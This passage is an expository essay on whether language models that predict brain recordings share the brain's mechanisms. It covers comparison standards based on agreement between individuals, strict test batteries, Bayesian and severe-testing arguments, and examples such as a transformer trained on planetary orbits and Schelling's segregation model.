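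Different language models can tie. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) compared four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on fMRI recordings of people reading. The version with 3 billion parameters matched the recordings about as well as those with 7 and 14 billion, and only the 1.5-billion version was clearly worse.

The 80% figure does not carry over to brain data. Avitan and Golan warn that their results can't be used to estimate the size of the problem there, because a choice among three photographs is a single response, while a brain recording contains thousands of continuous signals. More signals could make the right model easier to identify. But language recordings are noisy and often cover a few hundred sentences, whereas even the easier photograph task needed millions of choices.

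The right model is also harder to identify when the candidates are similar. Language models that learned to predict the next word from similar web text probably differ less from each other than image networks with different kinds of training do, so two such language models should be hard to tell apart. A static embedding and a transformer differ more, and a recovery test might separate them with much less data.

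Researchers could run such a test on existing language recordings by fitting GPT-2 XL to the Pereira data, treating its predictions plus realistic noise as new recordings, and checking whether GPT-2 XL beats the other 42 models in Schrimpf's comparison. If it rarely did, the original ranking would be weak evidence of which model is closest to the brain. Even a good result would not prove the ranking right, because in a real experiment the true model, the brain itself, is never among the candidates.

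### Using other brains as the standard

Researchers can ask whether a model resembles a brain as closely as another brain does, instead of asking which model scores highest. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a general standard. The test measures the difference between every pair of individuals and between the model and each individual. The model passes if it differs from the individuals no more than they differ from one another, and if it also behaves like them.

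What counts as a good match depends on the score. Some vision models already reach about 90% of the agreement between animals on common benchmarks, which Feather and colleagues take as a sign that the field needs new ones. Noise can also let a model predict a person's brain recordings better than other people's recordings do, as in Caucheteux and King's MEG data. The comparison is fair only if researchers correct for this noise, as Feather and colleagues recommend.

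Comparing brains with each other can also show how flexible the map should be. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, look for the strictest kind of map that still predicts one individual's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They then use it to compare models with brains, predicting in both directions. They first tried this on copies of one network trained from different random weights. A linear map predicted one copy from another only moderately well, because each layer ends with a nonlinear function. A map that inverted this function, applied linear weights and then reapplied the function predicted much better, and was also better at telling the layers apart.

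A stricter method, which paired individual units, did worse at both prediction and separating the layers. A far more flexible neural network predicted about as well as the best map but separated the layers less clearly. Thobani's team also found maps that were both accurate and specific in recordings from mice and people, and concluded that there is "no inherent tradeoff" between prediction and identification. This is compatible with Avitan and Golan's result, because they varied only the size of a linear map. Thobani's team also tested specificity by checking whether a map could separate different layers or brain areas, which is easier than picking the right model of one area from twenty candidates.

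*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement about the relations between brain areas. The study compared 47 image and video models with 19 visual areas, using fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second video clips. By the usual scores, several quite different models were about equally good for most areas. In almost every area, the best models with a fitted linear map agreed with the recordings at least as well as two people's recordings agreed with each other, so that score could not distinguish between those models.

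The team then described each area by its similarity to all the others. They compared activity in one person's V1, the first visual area of the cortex, with activity in every visual area of another person. The resulting list of scores was much the same from person to person and differed from area to area. A good model of V1 should produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person's V1 scores 0.9 with another's V1, 0.6 with a middle area and 0.2 with a late one:

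| | Score with V1 | Score with a middle area | Score with a late area | Correlation with V1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | almost 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | about −0.9 |

Both models score 0.5 for V1 on the usual measure. But Model 2 resembles the late area more than it resembles V1, which no real V1 does, so it probably contains a mix of features from different areas.

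All 47 models reproduced the patterns less well than another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest ordinary scores, reproduced them poorly for most areas. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to be among the best on both measures, few candidates remained for most areas. They required a high ordinary score as well because the correlation ignores the overall level, so a model that predicts everything weakly could have the right pattern.

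How well a language model predicts different parts of the brain can also help identify the model. *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (2021) measured how well each of many language representations predicted every voxel. Its method could usually match two representations to their patterns of scores, although accuracy was below chance for a few pairs. This shows that the patterns differ between representations, but not that any of them resembles the pattern of a real language area. Language areas also respond to sentences similarly to one another, so their patterns may be less distinctive than those of visual areas.

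### A strict battery of tests for language models

Xiao Jia of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, combined several of these standards in a framework called L-PACT. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* applied it to existing recordings of people watching films, listening to a podcast and listening to stories. To pass, a model had to do all of the following, and do so in repeated recordings:

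- It had to predict brain activity better than simple features of the stimulus and better than the strongest of several controls, such as random features with the same autocorrelation or the model's own features shifted in time.
- It had to reproduce the pattern across electrodes or sensors better than the controls did.
- Removing one kind of information, such as surprisal, had to lower the prediction of the matching brain responses more than of others.
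- It had to come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 cases passed any of the four tests. Jia ran positive controls to check that a pass was possible. An artificial signal added to simulated data passed all four tests. In the film recordings, the pattern from one session matched the pattern from another well enough to pass the pattern test, but patterns from different people listening to the podcast did not pass it.

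The coverage was narrow, with 134 of the 146 cases coming from the MEG recordings of stories and the largest model having only 1.7 billion parameters. Requiring a model to beat its strongest control is also a severe test. If a model and eight controls were equally good and differed only by chance, the model would beat all eight only one time in nine. Some controls, such as the model's features with the words in a different order, also keep much of the information about the language. Jia acknowledges that the controls may absorb real effects.

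A later paper by the same author, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026), found more positive results. It used eight models, again with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and counted the prediction test separately. Of 432 combinations of recording, model, layer and type of information, 67 met the criterion, with 38 in the film recordings, 29 in the podcast and none in the MEG recordings. Of those 67, 18 came from the layer that represents words without context, 23 from middle layers and 26 from final layers.

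These positive results disappeared when Jia averaged over participants. The models did worse than the strongest control in all three sets of recordings, and their average correlation with brain activity was at most 0.006 and not reliably above zero. Before any comparison with controls, only 5,541 of 11,232 correlations were positive, about half, as we would expect if most predictions had failed. Other teams have predicted brain activity from recordings of the same podcast much more successfully, so Jia's processed data or method probably lost much of the signal. If so, most of the failures show that this analysis could not detect a match, and they are weak evidence against the matches other teams have found.

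## When does predictive success count as evidence of mechanism?

A score can fail to pick out the right model even when that model is among the candidates. With real brains the problem is harder, because researchers have to get from the score to a conclusion about how the brain works. In 2023 the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued that the usual route is logically invalid. It goes like this:

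- If a model works like the brain, it predicts brain activity.
- This model predicts brain activity.
- Therefore, this model works like the brain.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes streets wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a cleaning lorry may have gone by. Under the opening premise, a model that works like the brain will predict it well, but other models might too. Guest and Martin point out that most researchers already accept that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. These researchers therefore can't assume that whatever predicts the brain works like it.

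Predicting brain activity doesn't show that a model works like the brain, because models that work differently can predict it too. Language models do so with perfect access to thousands of earlier words, which no listener has.

The premise does imply that a model that doesn't predict brain activity doesn't work like the brain. In practice, drawing that conclusion from a failed prediction requires further assumptions, for instance that the recordings contain enough signal and that a linear regression can extract it. Jia's analysis of the podcast recordings probably didn't meet these assumptions.

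### How much a match should change our minds

Scientists rarely claim that a successful prediction proves a theory, and one reply to Guest and Martin is that a match makes a shared mechanism more probable, as a wet street makes rain more probable. How much more probable depends on how likely the match was anyway. Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Write M for a shared mechanism and R for regularity capture, and suppose for simplicity that one or the other must be true:

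P(M | match) = P(match | M) × P(M) / [P(match | M) × P(M) + P(match | R) × P(R)]

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a researcher begins with a probability of 0.30 for a shared mechanism, which leaves 0.70 for regularity capture. A model with a shared mechanism would match the recordings with a probability of 0.9, and a model that only captures regularities would match them with a probability of 0.7. After a match, the probability of a shared mechanism is

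0.9 × 0.30 / (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36

so the match has moved the researcher by only six percentage points. Now suppose the researcher starts again from 0.30 and runs a test that a model with a shared mechanism would pass with a probability of 0.8, and the other kind of model with a probability of 0.1. After a pass, the probability is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. The table adds a third, extremely strict test.

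| Test | Chance of passing with a shared mechanism | Chance of passing by regularity capture | Probability of a shared mechanism after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match on ordinary text | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Discriminating test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Extremely strict test | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The strict test is difficult, but that alone doesn't make it informative. A pass would be impressive, but even the right model would nearly always fail, so a failure barely changes the starting probability of 0.30. The same may be true of L-PACT, the battery of tests that none of Jia's 146 cases passed.

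A value as high as 0.7 for regularity capture is plausible. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that a model and the brain must fit to some degree if they behave alike, because both must then represent some of the same features. Nobody knows how much fit would justify claiming that they perform the same computations, and even two human brains do not match perfectly.

A long list of matches is also weaker evidence than it seems. With these numbers, each match multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so eight independent matches would be roughly as much evidence as one pass on the discriminating test. But matches on different recordings aren't independent. If GPT-2 XL predicts one dataset because its embeddings represent which words occur, it will very probably predict the next dataset for the same reason. After the first match, the second is nearly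 certain under either explanation, so it adds almost no evidence.

Flexible analysis makes matches less informative too. Suppose that choosing the best layer, delay and way of condensing a sentence raises the chance of a match from 0.9 to 0.95 if the model works like people, and from 0.7 to 0.9 if it only captures regularities in text. A match then raises the researcher's probability that the model works like people from 0.30 to 0.31.

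Many studies have a weakness: they don't use control analyses to estimate how often a model without the brain's mechanism would still match the data. Hadidi's team showed that OASM, a model that contains no information about language, did as well as GPT-2 XL on shuffled splits. GPT-2 XL's score on those splits was therefore to be expected whatever it did with language.

### Severe tests

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a similar demand in 2023, using an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test of a claim is severe if it would very probably expose an error in the claim if there were one. In the table, a severe test is one that a model has a low chance of passing by capturing regularities in text. Mayo's standard doesn't need a starting probability, which helps when researchers disagree about what to believe at the outset. Bowers's team think severe testing is especially important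 for networks with many adjustable weights, because these can solve a task in several ways.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes a language model that received further training with the added goal of making the geometry of its embeddings resemble fMRI responses to 627 sentences. This raised the CKA score between the model and the recordings from 0.095 to 0.337. The score also reached 0.31 when the recordings were shuffled across sentences and when they were replaced with random noise. These controls recovered between 83% and 92% of the score, depending on the comparison. Because the score barely distinguished real recordings from the controls, the increase alone is not good evidence that the model learned something from the brain. Under the study's design, the brain data count as beneficial only if the real recordings beat both controls.

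Guest and Martin recommend that researchers first state which mechanism they believe the brain uses, then build a model that has it, and then check the model's predictions. A match would then support a claim made beforehand, and a mismatch would count against it. Engineers instead built language models to predict text, and neuroscientists looked afterwards for principles the models share with the brain.

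### The same answers by different procedures

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished between matching a system's behaviour and sharing its mechanism. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same procedure, built from the same basic operations.

Every function can be computed by many different procedures. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, someone can add them one at a time or calculate *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both methods give the same answers, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how much effort they take. Adding one at a time takes 99 additions for 100 numbers and 999 for 1,000, while the formula takes three operations in both cases. If a person takes about ten times as long over 1,000 numbers as over 100, that person isn't using the formula. Pylyshyn considered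 changes in time and effort from problem to problem to be among the best available evidence about procedures.

Garden-path sentences slow readers more than expected, which is evidence of this kind. De Varda compared reasoning models with people's thinking time to look for the same kind of evidence, but Vankov's team questioned whether text length is a good measure of effort.

Brain scores are meant to go beyond weak equivalence by comparing what happens between input and output. Tosato and colleagues argue that many comparisons of language models and brains look only at inputs and outputs, which can mislead. But even a high brain score doesn't establish how either system arrived at the features they share.

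### A network that predicted orbits

Nobody knows the brain's procedure, so nobody can check whether a good predictor uses it. The equivalent check is possible in physics, where the laws are known. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws, and it learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately. They then trained it a little further on a related task, calculating the force on a planet. This should be easy for a system that has acquired Newton's laws, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them. The network did badly, and the formula that best described its answers was not Newton's law of gravitation.

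A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a planet moves round its sun in a circle and covers the same angle θ in each time step. Its next position is then always

next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position

This rule is exact. It needs only θ, which anyone can measure from the earlier positions, and it contains no masses or forces. But it can fail when conditions change. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, Newton's laws predict that the planet would move onto an ellipse that brought it as close as a third of its old distance from the sun, while the rule would still predict the old circle.

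Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, use the orbit study as a warning to brain scientists. The network failed to recover the true process, even though that process was simple, well defined and present in the training data. Their older example is Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, in which the planets move on circles whose centres move on larger circles. The theory predicted the planets' positions accurately but was false.

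The orbit study shows that very accurate prediction does not guarantee the right mechanism, even in a system far simpler than a brain. The network might still have contained something like Newton's laws. Vafa's team measured what it could readily use when it learned a new task from limited data, and this training might not have reached everything the network held. Networks do sometimes capture the structure behind their data. Serre and Pavlick accept that language models represent parts of speech and grammatical relations, and that these representations affect what the models do.

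### What a mechanistic model would need

In an influential account, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argue that explaining a mechanism takes more than prediction. A model explains a mechanism if its parts correspond to parts of the real system and the relations between its parts correspond to causes and effects. Taken strictly, this account excludes every artificial network, because nobody can pair the weights of GPT-2 with particular synapses.

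Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, a philosopher and a neuroscientist at Stanford University, think this is too strict, since nobody can pair one person's neurons with another's either. They propose two conditions for a network, which Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) apply to language models in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*. The network must run on the kind of input that people receive and broadly predict their behaviour, and its internal parts must correspond to the brain's at a suitable level of detail. Cao and Yamins judge this correspondence by the mappings that relate one individual's brain to another's, a standard that Thobani's team later turned into a method.

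Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current language models fall short of these requirements. Evidence from reading supports this conclusion for behaviour, since the models greatly underestimate how much garden-path sentences slow readers down. In brain research, most models also receive text as input, while human listeners hear sound.

The phrase "a suitable level of detail" could mean many things. Even two people's brains don't correspond neuron by neuron, but almost any artificial network corresponds to a brain if both are described only as large networks whose units add up weighted inputs. Guest and Martin raised this concern, arguing that some of the properties researchers cite as common to brains and networks are too general to be useful. Someone who claims a shared mechanism therefore has to specify the level of detail and show that models without the mechanism fail at that level.

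### Do brains and language models share a code?

In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) claim that brains and language models are alike at the level of representation, because both arrived at the same format for representing language, a population code. They accept that an encoding model can't show by itself that the brain has a similar architecture or algorithm, and they say that language models differ substantially from brains in their circuits, learning rule, objective and training material. In a population code, each unit responds to a mixture of features, so no single unit stands for a word or a rule. The information lies in the pattern across many units and in the distances and directions between patterns. In a well-known example from word embeddings, taking the pattern for "king", subtracting "male" and adding "female"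 gives roughly the pattern for "queen".

They add that both systems learn this code by picking up statistical patterns in context. They use "statistical patterns" broadly, to include which words occur together, the agreement between a verb and a distant subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet were missing", and the way "cold" changes its meaning in talk about the weather, a person or the flu. On this view, the remaining question is whether the brain and the model hold the same patterns in the same form.

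Their opponents are mainly linguists who think that the mind applies rules to symbols. Nastase's team reply that much of language doesn't follow compact rules. English speakers say "he drove her crazy" but not "he drove her sad", and a model that has learned the usage gets this right without a rule. They also cite recordings of brain activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. Embeddings from Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, predicted this activity much better than phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) or parts of speech did. Researchers could still recover approximate phoneme categories from Whisper's speech embeddings, although nobody had built phonemes into the model.

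We would expect embeddings to predict better than symbolic features under either explanation, because an embedding gives a regression hundreds of numbers for each word and a part-of-speech label gives it very few. The comparison is therefore less decisive than it looks. The shared format can't produce the match, because Parra's protein models have it too and hardly predicted the brain.

Azizpour's team found that the brain activity before a word is not simply an early copy of the response to that word. Nastase's team regard this as consistent with their account, because they expect the brain to anticipate many features of the likely next words at once, without settling on one word. But an early copy would presumably have counted as support for prediction too, and a result tests a theory only if the opposite result would have counted against it. Azizpour's team also found that adding upcoming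 words to the regression did not improve its fit to MEG and ECoG data until the listener heard those words. This finding is harder to reconcile with Nastase's account.

In *No country for old linguists*, Elliot Murphy (2026) agrees that the brain doesn't process language in a set of separate boxes, and thinks that research comparing models with brains is worth doing. Murphy's narrow objection is that a match can constrain hypotheses about mechanisms but doesn't by itself identify a mechanism.

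Timing how long a person takes to sum the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can rule out one method without showing which method they use. If the time grows with *n*, that rules out the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, but the person could be adding upwards from 1, downwards from *n*, or in some other order. Brain data similarly count against some models of language. In Hadidi's reanalysis, static embeddings scored below every contextual model, but that still leaves many contextual models, which may work in different ways.

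Murphy also accuses Nastase's team of going beyond their own caveat, by moving from a match to "shared computational principles" and finally to a "fully mechanistic model" of language. The charge is partly fair. In their conclusion, they attribute the success of language models to the same computational principles that govern biological brains, which goes further than the shared format they had set out to defend. But when they call a language model "a fully mechanistic model that processes natural language", they may mean only that every step inside it can be inspected, which is true but implies nothing about the brain.

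Both sides agree that decoding a structure from a system does not show that the system uses it. Nastase's team warn of this when grammatical structure is recovered from inside a language model, and Murphy (2026), in *Formal Properties of Language as Constraints on Neural Dynamics*, makes a similar point about brains. Murphy begins with properties that linguists attribute to grammar and asks which neural processes could preserve them. One is grouping, which determines whether "old" in "old men and women" applies to the men alone or to everyone. In simulations, the processes from which grouping was easiest to decode violated the required properties. Accurate decoding therefore can't show which mechanism is right. Murphy's list of properties comes from the kind of linguistic theory that Nastase's team reject, so they need not agree with Murphy about which processes to rule out. But the point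 about decoding doesn't depend on that list, and it applies equally to their own evidence, because decoding a model's features from brain activity does not show that the brain computes with them.

*Linguistics and human brain* takes an intermediate position. It discusses a measure from language models of how word meanings combine into sentence meaning, which correlates with fMRI responses. The review infers only that the models encode variables that matter when people combine meanings, not that people and models use the same algorithm. It recommends testing such measures against predictors from linguistic theory, such as who does what to whom, and checking what each explains beyond word frequency and surprisal.

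### Showing what is possible

A model can teach us something about people even if it works nothing like them. Suzuki and Sugawara borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that produced something, and how-possibly explanations, which show one way it could have come about. Models that provide how-possibly explanations are called modal models because they concern what is possible or necessary.

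In his 1971 model of segregation, Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind, for example, fewer than a third. The counters soon separated into blocks, although none needed a majority of its own kind around it. The model doesn't show why any real city is segregated, but it does undermine the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice.

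Some linguists claim that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without innate knowledge specific to language. If a language model with no such knowledge built in learns a grammatical pattern, we should be less confident that the pattern requires that knowledge, even if the model does not resemble a child.

Predictive success is stronger evidence of mechanism when the model learned under conditions realistic for a child, including the amount of text. Nastase and colleagues cite results from the BabyLM challenge and a related project suggesting that models can learn some grammar from the amount of language a child might hear.

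Another question is whether the same languages are easy for models and people to learn. Suzuki and Sugawara report the critics' argument that models learn artificial languages with unnatural structures as easily as real ones, while infants struggle with the unnatural ones. But Nastase's team cite some evidence that patterns people can't learn are harder for models too. If the critics are right, a language model can show how English might be learned, but not why human languages have the forms they do.

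Suzuki and Sugawara attribute much of the dispute over language models to treating explanation as all or nothing. Some linguists dismiss the models as irrelevant because they are not how-actually explanations, meaning accounts of what happens in people. Others would replace linguistic theory with the models, mistaking a demonstration of what is possible for a how-actually explanation. Suzuki and Sugawara place the two kinds of explanation at the ends of a continuum, and a model moves towards the how-actually end as it meets more of Cao and Yamins's conditions.

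### If a model only predicts

According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on networks trained on vast amounts of brain data, hoping that these will keep improving as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released such models or began building them in 2026. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it.

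If a model turns out only to predict human data, researchers can't treat its internal workings as a description of the brain. They can't conclude that people hold several sentence structures in mind just because a transformer does, or that children learn by predicting words just because GPT-2 did. Serre and Pavlick warn that we would then have replaced one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity.

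Prediction without a shared mechanism would still have many practical uses. Serre and Pavlick mention brain stimulation that adapts to a Parkinson's patient's needs, detection of early signs of depression, and devices that help people walk after a spinal injury. A device that relies on predicting what a group of neurons will do next can work without an explanation of why they do it. But treatment changes the system the model learned from, as doubling the sun's mass would change a planet's orbit. Some neuroscientists hope to build "digital twins", simulations that produce data indistinguishable from a particular person's, and test treatments on them. A twin that has matched only recordings of an untreated brain may be wrong about a treated one, so researchers would have to test its predictions about interventions too.

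Researchers can also use predictors to find what a theory has missed. Binz's team used Centaur this way to improve a simple rule for how people choose between products, and they could test the new rule directly on people's choices.

A language model's internal activity can also suggest hypotheses about the brain. Serre and Pavlick describe experiments in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers to that activity. One list makes the model answer "good" with its opposite, "bad", and another makes it answer with the Spanish word "bueno". The same lists work across contexts, so the model seems to store relations between concepts as consistent directions in its activity. If human concepts are organised in a similar way, brain responses to a word and its opposite should differ along roughly the same direction for many pairs of words. Neuroscientists can test this with brain recordings, and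 we would learn something about the brain from the result even if the model works differently.
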